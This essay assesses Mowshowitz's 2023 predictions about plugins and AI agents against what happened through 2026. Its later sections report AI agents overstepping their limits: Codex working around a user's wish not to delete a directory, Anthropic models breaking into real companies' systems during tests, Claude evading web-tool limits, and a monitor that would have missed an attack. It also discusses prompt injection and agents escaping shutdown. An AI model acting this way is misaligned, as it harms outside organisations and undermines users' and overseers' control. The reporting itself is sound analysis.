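*Testing GPT-4 with math plugins* describes Aaronson's favourite case, a physics problem whose correct answer is infinity. GPT-4 set up the integral perfectly and sent it to Wolfram|Alpha, which reported that it did not converge. GPT-4 apologised for its mistake and tried again several times, but never treated the result as the answer. Aaronson rated GPT-4 with plugins as a B or B+ student. He thought it could solve maybe a third of difficult word problems, too few to rely on but astounding by the standards of a few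 years before.

Davis and Aaronson warn that their test sets were too small and haphazard to support statistically valid conclusions, and that the scores mean little in themselves because the choice of problems was arbitrary. The gap between the two plugins is therefore no reason to prefer either. They also ran few tests on GPT-4 alone, so their confidence that it was much better with a plugin rests on expert judgement rather than measurement.

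Davis and Aaronson found that the official Wolfram plugin helped. They mention another research group that had connected GPT models to Wolfram with its own prompts instead of a plugin and found that performance got worse. Davis and Aaronson thought the difference in method mattered. This is some evidence that OpenAI and Wolfram had built something better than what a developer would improvise, but the two groups used different problems, and the comparison can't show whether training or a better prompt made the difference.

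Davis found that o1-preview did much better without any plugin. Its remaining mistakes mostly involved spatial reasoning, such as failing to recognize that an astronaut on the far side of the Moon can't see the Earth. The problems had been online for a year, so the answers might have been in its training data, but he doubted that this explained much of the gain. The improvement suggests that in 2023 GPT-4 often failed to set up problems correctly, which a calculator does not fix. By late 2026 AI models had moved far beyond such problems and were solving open questions in research mathematics.

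### What became of plugins

By June 2023 plugins were already in doubt. *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, a blog post that its publisher later withdrew, reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not think plugins other than browsing had product-market fit, meaning that not enough people wanted them. Altman reportedly suggested that many companies thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT but really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. He also did not expect to bring plugins to the API soon, although OpenAI had announced that plan in March.

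The remark is second-hand, but it matches what the software developer Simon Willison reported in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* (2023). He used browsing and the code interpreter every day but had not found a third-party plugin that he kept using. He agreed with another writer that chat was a poor way to operate a service, because people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website. If this was typical, Mowshowitz was right that companies would rush to build plugins but overestimated, at least in 2023, how much difference most of them would make to users.

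OpenAI stopped users from starting new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its developer forum. It replaced plugins with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people could set up for a particular purpose without writing code. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI as saying that custom GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins. Wolfram replaced his plugin with a custom GPT.

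In 2023 OpenAI predicted that open standards would emerge for connecting AI models to other software, and offered its plugin format as an early attempt. The standard that caught on was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins* (Timms, 2026) reports that OpenAI adopted it in 2025. Nick Timms's company sells a shared email inbox, and its single MCP connection works with both ChatGPT and Claude. The trick with Claude and Llama that had surprised Mowshowitz became the normal way to build such connections.

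OpenAI launched apps inside ChatGPT in 2025 and invited outside developers to submit their own that December (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). The apps could order groceries or search for an apartment, much as the first plugins had. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI brought back the old name, replacing its App Directory with a Plugin Directory, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). It is now retiring custom GPTs and encouraging people on all plans to use plugins instead (OpenAI, *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*). For most of the affected business customers, the retirement date is 11 December 2026 (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, 2026).

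A ChatGPT plugin in 2026 can include more than a 2023 plugin did. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes a package that can combine connections to outside services with "skills", or reusable instructions for a task. ChatGPT uses an installed plugin automatically when it is relevant to a request. Some plugins can also prompt ChatGPT to act when something happens elsewhere, such as a colleague editing a document. Users still have to authorise access to their accounts, and employers can restrict which actions a plugin may take. OpenAI reviews selected plugins for quality, reliability and usefulness and gives them a "Verified" badge, but it warns organisations that the badge does not replace their own privacy and security reviews. People who see the badge may well assume that no further review is needed, much as the LessWrong commenter feared in 2023.

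## What did he expect from agents, and what has happened since?

Mowshowitz says very little in the plugins post about agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by choosing and carrying out their own actions. Near the end he mentions a screenshot of someone using plugins with another company's model by running an "AgentExecutor" chain, and comments, "Oh good. Safe." AgentExecutor was part of LangChain, a popular programming library. It let a language model pick a tool, ran the tool, returned the result to the model, and repeated this until the model indicated that the task was finished. He also worries about assistants that requested all of a user's permissions so that they could act alone.

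He was more explicit a few days later, in *AI #5*. In a paper about GPT-4, Microsoft researchers had called giving language models "agency and intrinsic motivation" a fascinating and important direction for future research. Mowshowitz thought it would do harm. He already thought the worst thing a person could do was found a new company to advance AI capabilities, and he now called giving models agency and motivation the worst way to do it. He agreed with the researcher Alex Lawsen that an AI might do exactly what people designed it to do, and that this simpler problem comes before the usual fear that an AI meant to be helpful will do something else. He predicted that "there will be an agent" and "there will be a goal."

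### AutoGPT

By mid-April, AutoGPT had reached number one on GitHub. The game designer Toran Bruce Richards had written it, and Mowshowitz discussed it at length in *On AutoGPT* (2023). It worked as a loop:

1. The user sets a goal, such as researching a market.
2. GPT-4 generates tasks that would help to reach the goal.
3. It ranks them.
4. It carries out the first one, using tools for web browsing and other access.
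5. The program stores the result outside the model, so that the agent can keep track of more than fits in the context window.
6. GPT-4 looks at what it has done so far, corrects itself, adds new tasks and goes back to step 3.

The goal here comes from the surrounding program, not from GPT-4, and the program keeps repeating it to the model. Such a program was easy to write. The venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima made a similar one, BabyAGI, by asking GPT-4 to write the code for his idea.

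An agent of this kind splits a task into smaller tasks until it reaches ones it can do directly, so its success depends on how reliably it does those. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and all of them have to succeed. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the job about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time. A modest improvement in the model can therefore be enough to make an agent useful.

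In April 2023 the agents were close to useless. AutoGPT lost focus, got stuck in loops and left things half finished. Mowshowitz first wrote that it had accomplished "Nothing, absolutely nothing", then softened this because some people had found it quicker than GPT-4 or Bing for market research. He expected it to improve in large jumps as people fixed the obvious weaknesses.

### Plan B

Despite what he had written in *AI #5*, Mowshowitz thought it was good that people were building agents now. His Plan A was for AIs not to be agents at all. He could imagine a far more capable GPT that answered questions about fusion power or how to make people smarter, without pursuing goals of its own. He wasn't sure this was technically possible, because a model that learns to predict human writing has to learn a lot about how people pursue goals, and it might start to pursue some itself during training.

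But Plan A also required people not to build agent software around the models, and they had built it almost immediately. Someone had already made ChaosGPT and told it to destroy the human race. One LessWrong commenter reported that the most common trial task in AutoGPT's chat server was to make paperclips, a joke about a well-known thought experiment in which an AI with that goal destroys the world.

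Plan B assumes that people will build agents and concerns when they should start. If they wait until models are very capable, the world will go suddenly from having no agents to having powerful ones, a danger Mowshowitz called an "agent overhang". If they start with weak models, agents will become more capable gradually, and people will get warnings and chances to correct mistakes while the mistakes do little harm. He wanted experiments at every stage to find out how much damage agents could do, such as telling an agent to collect gold in an online game and seeing whether it took over the game's world. He also asked sceptics to say in advance what result would worry them. The software entrepreneur Amjad Masad had proposed making money autonomously as the ultimate test of an agent, and Mowshowitz wondered whether passing it could serve as a warning sign.

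So he still thought agents were dangerous. Plan B is a choice between two bad options. It depends on the claim that nobody can stop people from building agents, and the events of spring 2023 were good evidence for that. It also assumes that people can learn about strong agents by watching weak ones fail, and that they will act on what they learn.

Sarah Constantin, whose essay Mowshowitz discusses in the same post, gave a reason to doubt the first of these assumptions. She thought a dangerous agent would need a model of cause and effect, and goals that stayed stable when its way of understanding the world changed. AutoGPT had neither. She didn't expect an agent with both in the 2020s and thought one unlikely in the 2030s. If she was right, people could learn little about dangerous agents from AutoGPT's failures. Mowshowitz replied that a working agent would be so profitable that people would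 solve these problems, perhaps after years of tinkering by "the whole internet". He was right about the incentives, but it is much harder to settle whether today's agents have the causal model and stable goals that Constantin described.

The commenters under the plugins post had already argued about the second assumption. The commenter who preferred models to be "terribly broken" while the stakes were low made the case for Plan B before Mowshowitz did. Another asked how long the stakes would stay low. A third agreed that people can learn from dangerous things, but only if those things leave their judgement intact. People eventually learned not to use nuclear weapons, this commenter argued, but propaganda and addictive drugs make people worse at learning, and advanced language models would too. The most awkward objection for Plan B is that OpenAI already knew the lesson and was carrying on,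 because a warning is of little use if the companies that receive it don't change what they build.

### The predictions of April 2023

Mowshowitz ended *On AutoGPT* with a long list of predictions. He apologised for putting few dates on them and expected to change his mind about many of them by the end of May.

In the short term, he thought AutoGPT and similar programs would remain "severely limited" and overhyped, with no run of major incidents or accomplishments. This held, probably for longer than he expected. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* says its author went back to programming because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become good enough to use without looking at the code. The author had the impression that this was not true before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 31 months after *On AutoGPT*.

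Mowshowitz guessed that agents would start to matter economically when they could use GPT-4.5 or something similar, or in about a year if that took a long time. A year was too short, but the guess about the model was better, since OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the same month Anthropic introduced Claude Code. In January 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball listed what he had done with coding agents in a month, and Mowshowitz reprinted the list in *Claude Coworks* (2026). The agents had sent and tracked his invoices, gathered and analysed every proposed state law on AI, and replicated three machine-learning papers. In March, Ball reported that an agent had worked on an economic research question for almost ten hours in a single session.

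He also expected a "human in the loop" for a good while, with agents drafting documents or proposing actions for a person to approve. This remained the default in mainstream products for nearly three years. Cowork, a version of Claude Code for office work that Anthropic launched in January 2026, still asked users before taking any significant action. In March Anthropic added an "auto mode" to Claude Code, in which a classifier checks each action, lets the safe ones through and blocks the risky ones.

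By 2026, human approval of agents' actions was sometimes a formality. In *Claude Code, Cowork and Codex #6* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes someone who saw the forecaster Peter Wildeford at the gym, alternating between deadlifts and pressing "Yes and don't ask again".

His prediction that people would feel growing pressure to give agents more authority was right. In the autumn of 2025, Willison said he was getting enormous value from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, but was also deeply concerned about the risks. OpenClaw, a free program for building agents that can use a person's files, email and calendar, came out a few months later. According to *Agents Unleashed*, its users soon directed over a million agents to open accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Cost overruns, exposed credentials and security breaches followed.

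Mowshowitz also predicted that at least one system would spread widely when it "really, really shouldn't have", and OpenClaw is a good candidate. In *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, Marcus told anyone who cared about device security or data privacy not to use it.

Mowshowitz also expected pressure for agents to care less about morality and harm to other people. This prediction is harder to judge. Some agents have since behaved recklessly, but that doesn't show that anybody wanted them to.

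He was right that prompt injection would be a major problem for agents. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, Willison's biggest complaint was how little detail the company gave about its defences against such attacks. But Mowshowitz wrote that people who ignored the problem and let an agent read their email would have "a high probability of regretting it". That can't be checked without knowing how many people did this and came to no harm.

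His boldest prediction was that by the end of 2023 people would have "set loose" the first agents on the internet that nobody could control or shut down. As far as anyone can tell, it failed, since no such agent came to public attention that year. AutoGPT was a poor candidate because it had to send every step to OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI could stop it by closing the account. Someone could have used an open model instead, but open models were much weaker.

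One reader of *On AutoGPT* took the danger seriously enough to write a kill switch for AutoGPT. Another replied that it would be harder to write one that a later agent would not notice and remove.

In early 2026, Mowshowitz still placed such an agent in the future, but he warned that the world was not far from one that would copy itself to the cloud before anyone could unplug the computer. He was discussing a story from Moltbook about an agent whose owner had told it to save the environment. The agent reportedly locked him out of his accounts, and a friend had to unplug the computer. Mowshowitz guessed that this had started as a joke and got out of hand.

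### Mowshowitz and his own agents

In 2023 Mowshowitz would not join the waitlist for a start-up's assistant. By January 2026 he was using Claude Code for his own projects, and he complained in *Claude Coworks* that the tool asked permission for too many harmless actions. He advised readers who feared that an agent would delete their files to copy the folder somewhere the agent couldn't reach. This is a sensible precaution against deletion, but it doesn't stop an agent from leaking what it reads.

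Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, criticised Mowshowitz for his enthusiasm about an agent that was helping to improve itself. He answered that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could well get everyone killed, and that people should still take full advantage of Claude Code for practical purposes. He conceded that he should have mentioned where such agents might lead. His two positions are consistent, since one more subscriber makes almost no difference to the danger. But in 2023 he had worried about everyone getting into "very bad habits", and habits spread through choices that are reasonable for each person who makes them. One of his readers also saw no contradiction, but saw "an obvious tension" and asked him to write about how to handle it.

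When Anthropic let Claude operate a computer's keyboard and mouse in March 2026, Mowshowitz headed his discussion "Never Go Full Computer Use". He had no objection if the computer was a strict sandbox with nothing important on it. If it had an ordinary Chrome setup or an email program, he told readers to consider what a person with unlocked access could do and assume the agent might do the same after the wrong prompt injection. He would not rely on permission requests for protection. He also warned that people who controlled the agent from a phone were exposed if someone cloned the phone.

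Mowshowitz planned to run auto mode without a sandbox because "I have things to do", although Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. But he advised against OpenClaw, which he thought was a sound idea with reckless execution. He expected that people would one day be foolish not to have a personal agent of this kind, but said that until then they should "stick to the coding agents".

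His rule for Moltbook, simpler than anything in the plugins post, was that people could connect an agent to the site or give it information they wouldn't want stolen, but never both at once. The rule doesn't depend on solving prompt injection, because an attacker who took over the agent would have no sensitive information to steal.

In the March post he also highlighted a failure by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex had noticed that the user didn't want it to delete a directory, but treated this as a technical restriction to work around. Mowshowitz called going around a user's intent in this way "a five alarm fire type of incident".

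### The incidents of 2026

Much more serious cases came out that summer. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a fuller report published in September, added a fourth incident. In each test the model had to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is normal in such tests. They worked for about 10 to 34 hours at a time.

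In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and fifteen real systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model generally carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the system was real, though the reruns suggest that this was partly luck.

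Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned with bias, reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. Although these were not the uncontrollable agents that Mowshowitz had predicted for 2023, they attacked real companies, and Anthropic found out only when it searched its test records afterwards.

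These events give Plan B some support. Anthropic had seen and published milder forms of both problems in earlier models, so the danger grew gradually. The company also changed its practices, adding closer monitoring, better-isolated test environments and new requirements for outside testers. In a simulated version of one such test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or pausing some training and releases, though "neither is stopping".

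The warnings came late, however. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that none of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions before being told. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic learned of it only in August because its first search missed it. Its tests before release had not led it to expect anything this severe. One of its new kinds of monitor would also have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the attack as a simulation. In 2023 Mowshowitz had predicted that evaluators would find alarming behaviour in a new model and that everyone would add safeguards, loosen their standards and release it anyway, but he had not allowed for evaluators failing to find the behaviour.

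In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases, some of them on US government websites. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real site, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and found minimal harm. But some happened in everyday internal use, and they resemble what Codex had done with the directory. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. The change did not apply to the agents its customers run.
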